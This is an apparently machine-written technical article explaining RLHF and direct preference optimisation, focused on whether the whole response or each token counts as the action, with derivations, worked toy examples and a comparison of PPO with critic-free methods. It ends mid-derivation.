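# RLHF and direct preference optimisation: the whole response or the token as the unit of action

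## RLHF, DPO and what counts as one action

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare the model's responses, a second network learns to predict which response they will prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the second network scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same kind of comparisons, using a loss much like an ordinary classifier's and no reinforcement learning. Both methods are part of post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text from the web and other large collections.

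RLHF is older than the chatbots that made it famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) takes as its primary reference a set of 2017 experiments in which people chose between stretches of play in Atari games. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler route to the same end, and developers adopted it for well-known models including Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 (Lambert, *Direct Alignment Algorithms*). In 2026, preference training is one part of a recipe with many more stages, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

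In reinforcement learning, a learner observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. When the learner is a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the action could be the next token or the whole response. The algorithm of classical RLHF treats each token as an action, while the derivation of DPO treats the whole response as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call this a mismatch between two methods that solve the same objective.

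### The classical pipeline

Write x for a prompt and y for a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The policy, π, is the language model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each next token. Multiplying these probabilities along the response gives the probability of the response as a whole:

π(y|x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

One network therefore defines both a choice among tokens and a choice among complete responses, which is why either can pass for the action.

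*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version of the pipeline. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 models in three stages to produce InstructGPT.

The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the starting point for the later stages and also serves as the reference policy, π_ref, which the trained policy should stay close to.

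Then comes the reward model. For each of some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs, where a pair consists of a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same prompt. Turning such pairs into scores requires an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

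P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

With equal rewards the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises it to 73 per cent and a lead of two points to 88 per cent. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising

L(r) = −E[ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) ]

where E is the average over the preference pairs. The reward model is itself a language model whose final layer gives way to one that outputs a single number. It reads the prompt and the complete response and returns one score. Nothing in the data marks the tokens that made a labeller prefer one response to the other.

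The scores have no natural zero, since adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the differences unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The scores are also only a rough guide to people's preferences. Labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had not been trained on with about 70 per cent accuracy.

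Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training seeks the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where the average now runs over prompts x from a dataset and responses y from the policy itself. The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and here it equals the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Without such a price, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the policy could drift to text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

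Text consists of discrete tokens, so one cannot directly differentiate this objective through the sampled responses. The standard tool is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions more probable. To limit the size of each step, PPO divides an action's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that produced the sample, and stops rewarding changes once this importance ratio has moved too far from one. Ouyang and colleagues set that limit at 0.2 in either direction, set β to 0.02 and trained for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts. For their final models, they also mixed in some ordinary next-token training to protect scores on standard benchmarks, but the rest of this section leaves out that extra term.

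### The best policy in closed form

PPO approaches the maximum in many small steps, but for a fixed reward the maximum can be written down directly. This result predates DPO, and its proof is short.

Take one prompt and treat π(·|x) as a free list of probabilities, one for each possible response, that must sum to one. The objective for this prompt is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

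Since r(x, y) equals β log exp(r(x, y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the bracket becomes

−β log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

The expression in the denominator looks like a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z(x), the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

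π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective is

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) )

Only the KL term depends on the policy. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the only optimal policy, and the objective's value at π* is β log Z(x).

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 2 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. B gains because it has the highest reward, but A remains fairly likely because it had the highest reference probability. Halving β to 0.5 reduces the reference policy's influence and raises B's probability to about 0.81. A response with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

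The formula is of little direct use for a real language model because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of just twenty tokens. The proof also assumes that the policy can take any form, but a network with a fixed number of parameters may only be able to approximate π*.

### From the closed form to the DPO loss

The step that produced DPO was to read the formula backwards. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, Rafailov and colleagues asked for which reward a given policy is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

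r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The troublesome Z(x) is still there. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. In that difference the term β log Z(x) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

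The example with three responses confirms this. With β = 1, the log-ratio for B is log(0.587/0.3), or 0.67, and for A it is log(0.360/0.5), or −0.33. The two log-ratios differ by exactly one, as the rewards do, and the calculation does not use Z(x).

What remains is to put this difference into the reward model's loss and to replace π*, which nobody knows, with the policy under training, π_θ. The result is the DPO loss:

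L_DPO(π_θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in the place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward, hence the subtitle of their paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. (The passage of *From r to Q* that goes over the same derivation contains a misprint: it has exp(r) where exp(r/β) belongs, and −Z(x) where +β log Z(x) belongs. The slip does no harm to the loss, because the term cancels in any case.)

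Dropping β log Z(x) does not change the optimal policy. If two reward functions differ only by a term f(x) that is the same for every response to a prompt, they predict the same preferences under the Bradley–Terry model, so preference data cannot distinguish them. They also have the same optimal policy, because the factor exp(f(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of π* and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every family of reward functions that differ only in this way contains exactly one with the form of an implicit reward, so DPO can represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can.

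In practice the loss needs four numbers for each preference pair: the log-probability of the chosen and of the rejected response, under the trained policy and under the reference policy. Each of these is a sum of token log-probabilities, as Lambert points out. The derivation itself never mentions tokens, though. The gradient for one pair is

−β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

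where r̂ is the implicit reward. A step down this gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. A single weight covers the whole pair, and every token in both responses shares it.

Unlike PPO, DPO in its basic form is also offline, meaning it learns from a fixed set of response pairs. PPO is online and keeps sampling new responses from the policy as it changes. The proof above shows that the two methods have the same optimum, assuming people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. It does not establish what happens with limited data and an imperfect network.

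### One short response, described twice

Everything since the closed form has treated the model as facing a contextual bandit, a decision problem named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The learner sees a context, picks one action and receives a reward, and then the episode ends. Here the context is the prompt and the action is the complete response.

The alternative is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a distribution over starting states. In the token-level MDP, as Rafailov and colleagues define it, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text plus the token. The starting states are prompts, and an episode ends when the model produces an end-of-response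 token.

Suppose the prompt is "Is the shop open?" and the model answers "Not today". If each word is one token, the response has three tokens, including the end marker.

| | Contextual bandit | Token-level MDP |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt; then the prompt and "Not"; then the prompt and "Not today" |
| Action | The response "Not today" | "Not"; then "today"; then the end marker |
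| Options at each decision | Every possible response | Every token in the vocabulary |
| Transition | None, as the episode ends | The chosen token joins the text, with no element of chance |
| Reward | One score for the response | One reward per token, which may be zero before the last |
| Number of decisions | One | Three |

The descriptions also differ in what the learner has to estimate. The value of a state is the return, or total future reward, expected from that state. The Q-function gives the expected return after a particular action there, and the advantage of the action is its Q-value minus the value of the state. In the bandit, the Q-function is the reward, because nothing happens after the action. In the token-level MDP, the Q-function for "Not" depends on everything that might follow, since "Not today" could be a helpful answer and "Not telling" a rude one. Estimating the advantage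 of single tokens is a form of credit assignment, the task of working out which tokens made a response good or bad.

### Where the mismatch lies

The reward model and the derivation of DPO both use the bandit formulation, in which the whole response is one action. The reward model compares two complete responses and does not evaluate partial ones. PPO, as RLHF developers commonly use it, uses the token-level MDP, in which each token is an action. It trains a second network, the value function, to predict the return from each partial response, and uses these predictions to calculate a separate advantage for each token.

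To run PPO on tokens, developers have to convert one score for a response into a reward for each token. The usual solution is to add the whole score at the final token and to charge the KL penalty as the response goes along. With sₜ for the text so far and aₜ for the next token, the reward at each step is

−β log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ), plus r(x, y) if aₜ is the last token

For "Not today", that makes three small penalties or bonuses, one per token, and one score. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the three logarithms add up to log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The total for the episode is therefore r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the same quantity that the bandit objective averages. The two descriptions therefore assign the same value to a finished response, but they differ on whether the learner should evaluate an unfinished one. Rafailov and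 colleagues see "an interesting contradiction" in classical RLHF because it learns its reward in a bandit setting and then optimises that reward token by token.

InstructGPT already contains the contradiction. "The environment is a bandit environment", write Ouyang and colleagues: it presents a prompt, expects a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. Their formula for the objective is also in terms of whole responses. Yet they add a KL penalty "at each token" and a value function, which they initialise from the reward model. An appendix adds that they estimated advantages by generalised advantage estimation, which combines value predictions from successive steps of an episode. A true bandit episode has only one step, so the learning algorithm does not treat the problem as a bandit.

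Lambert makes a similar division. He describes RLHF in general as having no state transitions and, in most cases, single-step episodes. In his discussion of implementation, PPO with a learned value function is the standard example of the token-level view, while DPO's objective is defined on the whole sequence. Even PPO keeps one feature of the bandit view, which is the lack of discounting. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, but RLHF implementations almost always don't, because the score applies to the whole response and there is no good reason to count its early tokens for less. On this reading, the unit of action depends more on the choice of algorithm than on the nature of text generation.

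Researchers hold four main views on how much that choice matters. The first is that both formulations have the same solution, since DPO can also be derived in the token-level MDP, with the same loss. The second is that a response to a single prompt is one action, so PPO's token-by-token value estimates are unnecessary. The third, opposing view is that each token needs its own reward, because a single score at the end gives too little information about which parts of a long response were good. The fourth is that RLHF and DPO differ mainly because RLHF fits a reward and DPO fits a policy, and that the unit of action is a lesser issue.

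## The view that both formulations have the same solution

Rafailov and colleagues claim in *From r to Q* that DPO and token-level RLHF share a solution. They derive DPO a second time, starting from the token-level MDP instead of the bandit, and reach the same loss. On this view, one can read a DPO model as assigning a reward to every token, even though people judged only whole responses.

### Solving the token-level problem backwards

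Give every token a reward r(s, a), where s is the text so far and a is the token. As Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, point out, any score for a whole response fits this form, with everything on the last token. The aim is to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) − β log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

The token-level objective is the same as the bandit objective because the token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on answering questions across languages, adds that this equality is exact for responses of varying length if the end marker counts as a token.

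The solution works backwards from the end. Suppose the best achievable value V*(s′) is already known for every text s′ that is one token longer than s, and let V* be zero for finished responses. The Q-value of token a is then

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V*(s′)

where s′ is s with a added. It remains to choose the next-token probabilities that maximise

Σ_a π(a|s) · [ Q*(s, a) − β log π(a|s) ]

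This has the same form as the problem of choosing among whole responses, and the same proof solves it. The maximum is

V*(s) = β log Σ_a exp( Q*(s, a)/β )

and exactly one policy attains it:

π*(a|s) = exp( (Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β )

The equations for Q* and V* are the soft Bellman equations. In an ordinary Bellman equation, the value of a state is the Q-value of its best action. The soft version instead uses a smoothed maximum of the Q-values, which approaches the ordinary maximum as β shrinks to zero. Applying the equations one token earlier each time, back to the prompt, gives the best next-token probabilities for every partial text.

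Substituting the equations into one another shows what V* measures:

V*(s) = β log E[ exp( remaining reward / β ) ]

where the average is over the ways in which the reference policy might complete the text s. For the prompt, this is β log Z(x), the logarithm of the partition function in the bandit solution. Blondel and colleagues prove the same identity. Multiplying the token probabilities of π* along a response therefore gives the bandit optimum. For the same reward, a token-level learner and a bandit learner would end up with the same model if both reached their maximum.

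Blondel and colleagues reach the same conclusion without reinforcement learning. Any distribution over complete responses splits into next-token distributions in exactly one way. The probability of a next token is the total probability of all responses that begin with the text so far followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all responses that begin with the text so far. Applying this rule to the bandit optimum produces the soft Bellman equation. The equation therefore follows from the chain rule of probability, and using it for text requires no further assumption about how people or models make decisions.

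### From token rewards to the DPO loss

In the bandit, the Q-function is simply the reward. With tokens it is not, so Rafailov and colleagues have to separate the immediate reward from the future. Rearranging the equation for Q* gives

r(sₜ, aₜ) = Q*(sₜ, aₜ) − β log π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) − V*(sₜ₊₁)

Taking the logarithm of the optimal policy gives Q*(sₜ, aₜ) = β log π*(aₜ|sₜ) + V*(sₜ). Putting the two together,

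r(sₜ, aₜ) = β log( π*(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ) + V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₊₁)

Now add this up over the response. The value of each intermediate text occurs twice, with a minus sign for the token that leads to it and a plus sign for the token that follows it. The sum telescopes, meaning that everything cancels except the two ends. At the far end the value is zero, so only the value of the prompt is left:

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + V*(x)

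Since V*(x) equals β log Z(x), this is the equation from the bandit derivation. The remaining steps are the same and give the DPO loss.

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) found the same result independently in *DPO Meets PPO*. Their version allows random transitions, which add a term that vanishes when the chosen token determines the next state. One line of their derivation omits a factor of β, but this doesn't affect the result. They draw a different practical lesson, that PPO should receive a reward for every token.

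Units between the token and the response work too. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models to reason in steps, notes that treating several tokens as one step changes neither the distribution over responses nor the optimal policy. This follows from the telescoping sum, since the values inside a step cancel and leave only those at its two ends. The unit can also be larger than a response. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) considers agents whose output a program decodes into an action, so several strings of tokens may produce the same action. If these strings have the same consequences, the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities under the reference policy, and the problem reduces to a choice among actions.

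Both derivations give the same loss and therefore the same gradient, so DPO training is identical under either one. But the token-level derivation changes what one can infer about the trained model. Rafailov and colleagues use it to test whether a DPO model's token rewards identify errors and whether beam search improves its output, and to explain why the probability of chosen responses often falls during training.

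### Why a model's logits are a Q-function

A language model first computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them, usually after dividing them by a temperature, and scaling the results to sum to one. If the temperature is β, this is the formula for π* above with the logits in place of Q*, and V* is the term that makes the probabilities sum to one.

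The reward for each token that corresponds to these logits is the token's logit minus both β log π_ref(a|s) and the value of the text with that token added. That value is zero if the token ends the response. By construction, the logits satisfy the soft Bellman equations for this reward. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

Behind this is a one-to-one correspondence, or bijection, between token rewards and optimal Q-functions. Each Q-function has a reward, as the subtraction shows. To see that two different rewards cannot share a Q-function, start from the ends of the finished responses and move backwards to the first token at which the rewards differ. Everything after that token is identical under both, so the next text has the same value. The Q-values must then differ by as much as the rewards do. (The paper's appendix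 leaves the term β log π_ref out of this argument, which does no harm because the reference policy is fixed.)

The bijection also holds outside the token-level MDP, although Rafailov and colleagues present it as a special property of that MDP because their proof needs a process that never returns to an earlier state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) covers discounted MDPs in general, including those that revisit states. Its results imply that the soft Q-function fully determines the reward whenever the reward depends only on the state and the action. With text, the correspondence holds even without a discount, because every response ends and no state recurs.

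Converting rewards to Q-values takes far more computation than converting Q-values to rewards. As Blondel and colleagues observe, the first requires working backwards through all possible continuations, while the second takes one subtraction per token, and a computer can do all the subtractions at once. DPO needs only the second conversion. It starts from a model, computes the reward for which that model would be optimal, and adjusts the model until this reward fits people's choices.

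The claim about logits alone gives little information about what a model has learned. It holds even for a network with random weights, which is optimal for a reward that no one would want. Rafailov and colleagues note that the implied reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. The claim becomes useful once training fits the implied reward to evidence about preferences.

Adding the same number to every logit at one point in the text leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the Q-values there. The implied reward for the next token goes up by that number, and the implied reward for the previous token goes down by the same amount. One policy therefore corresponds to many Q-functions and many rewards, which differ by shifts of this kind.

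### Potential-based shaping

That relation has a name from an older branch of reinforcement learning. Reward shaping is the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. It can go wrong. A bonus for every polite phrase, for instance, might produce a model that never gets past the pleasantries. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer was to assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and to pay the learner the change in potential at each step. Without discounting, the new reward is

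r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential can be any function of the state, even one that is useless as a guide to the goal, because the learner later loses whatever it gains from the potential now. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make the best policy worse in some MDP.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that in tasks that end, the potential of every final state must be zero. Otherwise the learner keeps the potential of the state it ends in, which makes endings with high potential more attractive than their reward justifies. The definition of shaping in *From r to Q* omits this condition, but its main theorem restores it by setting the value of finished responses to zero.

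Ng and colleagues worked with ordinary optimal policies, without a KL penalty. In the soft version, substituting r′ into the soft Bellman equations lowers V*(s) and every Q-value in state s by Φ(s). The optimal policy depends only on the difference between the Q-values and V*(s), so it stays the same.

The formula that led to the DPO loss is an example of shaping. Written the other way round, it reads

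β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The implicit reward of a token is thus its true reward, shaped with V* as the potential. It is also the token's optimal advantage if the Q-function omits the reference term. *Spectral Souping* (2026) defines the Q-function this way, as Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), and multiplies the exponential by π_ref instead, which gives the same policy and values.

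Earlier work had shown that replacing a reward with its optimal advantage keeps the best policy the same. Rafailov and colleagues add that the replacement preserves the predicted preferences between finished responses to the same prompt. They conclude that DPO can learn the best policy for any token reward. They also say DPO can represent any such reward, which is true only up to shaping.

### What whole-response labels leave open

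Judgements of whole responses can't distinguish between two token rewards, r and r′, that give the same total for every finished response to a prompt. However, two such rewards differ only by shaping, which can be proved in a few lines.

Let d(s, a) = r′(s, a) − r(s, a). A state is the text so far, so only one path leads from the prompt to any state s. Define Φ(s) as the sum of d along that path. Adding a token a produces the next state s′ and adds d(s, a) to the sum, so d(s, a) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the formula for shaping. At the prompt the path is empty, so Φ is zero. At the end of a finished response, Φ is the difference between the response's total rewards under r′ and r, which is zero by assumption.

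The converse also holds, because a potential that is zero at both ends adds nothing to the total reward. The potential of each unfinished text after the prompt can take any value, so the token rewards have one free number for each such text. Labels on whole responses could determine the totals, and therefore the best policy, but not the token rewards. Comparisons determine the totals only up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the best policy.

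Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for MDPs in general, where several paths may lead to the same state. Comparisons of complete episodes under the Bradley–Terry model determine the reward up to shaping, apart from rewards for steps that can never occur. Skalse and colleagues also show that comparisons of fragments of episodes, including single steps, would remove this ambiguity and determine the reward of every possible step. For text, labellers would have to judge which of two short fragments had earned more so far, whatever might come next, and it is hard to see how anyone could do this reliably.

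Both results assume unlimited data and a particular kind of human error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, so the size of the gap can be inferred from the error rate. If labellers always chose the better response, the data would show only the order of the responses' total rewards, but the best policy under a KL penalty also depends on the size of those rewards.

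### A two-token example

In a toy example, the language has two tokens, A and B, and every response is exactly two tokens long. The reference policy chooses each token with probability 0.5, and β is 1. The reward comes entirely at the end. It is ln 6 (about 1.792) for AA, ln 2 (about 0.693) for AB, and 0 for BA and BB, so exp(reward) is 6, 2, 1 and 1.

In the bandit formulation, each response has a reference probability of 0.25. Multiplying each probability by its response's exp(reward) gives 1.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to Z = 2.5. Dividing by Z gives the optimal probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

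The token-level calculation starts at the second token. After an A, the reference policy finishes with AA or AB equally often, so exp(V*) is the average of 6 and 2, which is 4. After a B, both values are 1, so the average is also 1. At the prompt, exp(V*) is the average of 4 and 1, which is 2.5, the same as Z. The optimal policy therefore starts with A with probability 0.5 × 4/2.5 = 0.8, and then chooses a second A with probability 0.5 × 6/4 = 0.75. The probability of AA is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, as before.

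| Response | Reward | Bandit optimum | Token probabilities | Implicit rewards of the tokens | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.792 | 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.470 and 0.405 | 0.875 |
| AB | 0.693 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.25 | 0.470 and −0.693 | −0.223 |
| BA | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.5 | −0.916 and 0 | −0.916 |
| BB | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.5 | −0.916 and 0 | −0.916 |

Each sum in the last column is 0.916 less than the reward, which is V* of the prompt, or log 2.5. The sums therefore match the rewards except for this constant, which cancels.

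The implicit token rewards differ quite a lot from the original ones. An initial A had an original reward of 0, but its implicit reward is 0.470 because it leads to better responses. The second A of AA had an original reward of 1.792, but its implicit reward is only 0.405 because part of the original reward was already expected after the first A. In this sense, a DPO model spreads a final score over the tokens before it, according to how much each token raises or lowers expected success. A human judge might divide the credit differently.

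Suppose the true reward had instead been 0.693 for a first A, 1.099 for a second A after it, and 0 for any other token. The totals would again be 1.792, 0.693, 0 and 0. People would make the same choices, the best policy would be the same, and the implicit rewards would still be 0.470 and 0.405. No number of comparisons between finished responses could show which set of token rewards was the true one.

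### The conditions for equivalence

The equivalence depends on several conditions besides the Bradley–Terry model.

| Condition | What breaks without it |
|---|---|
| The chosen token determines the next state | Random steps leave differences between expected and actual values in the sum |
| There is no discounting | Parts of the intermediate values stay in the sum |
| Both responses answer the same prompt | The values of the two prompts no longer cancel |
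| Both responses are finished | The values of the unfinished texts stay in the comparison |
| The policy class contains the optimum | RLHF and DPO may settle on different approximations |
| Optimisation is exact | The policies can differ wherever training stops |
| The data cover the responses | The loss does not determine the probabilities of missing responses |

The conditions on the policy class, optimisation and data concern the difference between fitting a reward and fitting a policy. They would apply even if every response were a single action rather than a sequence of tokens.

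The two formulations can have different solutions when the token-level learner discounts. In the toy language, suppose this learner multiplies everything after the first token by 0.9. Its optimal probability for an initial A falls from 0.8 to about 0.78, and AA's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.58. The bandit optimum stays the same because a bandit has no later step to discount. Assuming that people discount too would fix the derivation, but the resulting loss would give later tokens less weight and would no longer be DPO.

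A similar problem arises if developers average the KL penalty over the tokens instead of summing it. The penalty for a given departure from the reference policy then depends on the length of the response, and the closed form no longer applies. *Distill Where the Student Goes* uses such an average in training, so it offers the closed form only as intuition.

In the toy language, the unfinished responses A and B have earned no reward yet, so a labeller who judges them by their reward so far should choose each half the time. Under the optimal policy's implicit rewards, 0.470 and −0.916, A would win 80 per cent of the time. Training on the labeller's choices would therefore move the model away from the optimal policy. If the labeller also considered how each response was likely to continue, 80 per cent would be correct, so the assumption about what people judge matters as much as the point at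 which the text stops.

Exact optimisation is also a strong requirement. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, so nothing actively keeps the policy near the reference before training reaches that solution. They suggest this is one reason DPO overfits more easily than PPO. Rafailov and colleagues do not claim that the two methods train equally well, and they consider it largely an open question which performs better.

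Coverage may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that labellers of the toy language only ever compared AA with AB. Both begin with A, so the first token's implicit reward cancels from the DPO loss. The loss is lowest when a second A has a probability of 0.75, whatever the probability of the first. A model could therefore start with A only 1 per cent of the time and still fit the data perfectly, although nobody had judged the responses that made up the other 99 per cent of its output. PPO's reward model would have no training data on those responses either. But PPO applies the KL penalty to the policy's own output, and the first token alone would add about 0.64 to this model's penalty.

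Raheja and Pochhi report a general theorem by Song and colleagues to this effect. To guarantee convergence to the optimal policy, offline methods such as DPO need data that cover every response any policy might produce, whereas online reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the responses the optimal policy would produce. Zhong and colleagues prove a guarantee for their own offline method that also requires covering only the optimal policy's responses. The method learns a token reward and deliberately lowers its estimates where data are scarce, and its shortfall from the optimum typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

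## The view that a whole response is one action

If both formulations lead to the same policy, developers can choose between them on practical grounds. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) choose the bandit formulation. They argue that PPO uses considerable computation to evaluate partial responses, and that this has no benefit in RLHF. They report better results with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm from 1992 that can treat the whole response as one action.

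### How PPO gives each token an advantage

In PPO, each token's reward is a KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score for the whole response. PPO's value function, or critic, is usually another large language model that outputs a single number. PPO may therefore need four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic.

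Write V(sₜ) for the critic's prediction before token t, and rₜ for the token's reward. The temporal-difference residual measures how much the token changed the prediction:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The value after the last token is zero. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds the residuals of later tokens to a token's own, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

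Suppose the prompt is again "Is the shop open?" and the model answers "No sorry closed today". Each word is one token, and the end marker is a fifth. The reward model gives the answer a score of 1. Training has just begun, so the policy still equals the reference policy and the KL penalties are zero.

| Token | Critic's prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
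|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| "sorry" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.7 |
| "closed" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| "today" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| End marker | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With λ = 0, each token's advantage is just its own residual. "No" gets −0.1 because the prediction fell from 0.4 to 0.3. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before the token, so "No" gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

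Values of λ between 0 and 1 give a compromise. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write GAE as a weighted average of estimates computed one token ahead, two tokens ahead and so on. For "No" these estimates are −0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. With λ = 0.5 their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, and the average is 0.12.

The choice of λ trades bias against variance. At λ = 1, the advantage of "No" depends on the actual outcome, including the luck in the four later tokens, so it is right on average but noisy. A lower λ replaces some of that luck with the critic's predictions (bootstrapping), so the critic's errors affect the advantages. If the true value after "No" were 0.5 instead of the critic's 0.3, the correct advantage at λ = 0 would be 0.1, and the estimate of −0.1 would make the policy less likely to choose "No" when it should become more likely to. The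 estimate at λ = 1 would still be 0.6, because it does not use that prediction.

PPO applies clipping last, when it multiplies each advantage by the token's importance ratio. With the usual limit of 0.2, if "No" had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote the answer, raising it above 0.12 does not increase the objective for this sample.

### The case for dropping the critic

Ahmadian and colleagues point out that partial responses receive no true reward, since the KL penalties on each token don't measure quality. The environment also adds nothing between tokens. They conclude that the episode can be reduced to a prompt, a response and a score.

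Ahmadian and colleagues also question whether RLHF needs PPO's protection against noise. Researchers developed PPO for problems such as simulated robots, where training starts from a random network and updates can easily go wrong. A language model starts RLHF after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, when its choices are already narrow. In a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they found that after the first token of a response, about 60 per cent of the probability fell on the most likely token and more than 90 per cent on the 16 most likely.

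This is weaker support than it looks, because even a few likely options at each step combine into many possible responses. If the most likely token has a probability of 60 per cent at every step, the chance of choosing it twenty times in a row is about 1 in 27,000. Responses can therefore still differ a great deal, and so can their rewards. Only training runs can show whether the resulting noise matters.

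### REINFORCE and the leave-one-out baseline

For one prompt, the bandit objective is the average of the total return R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

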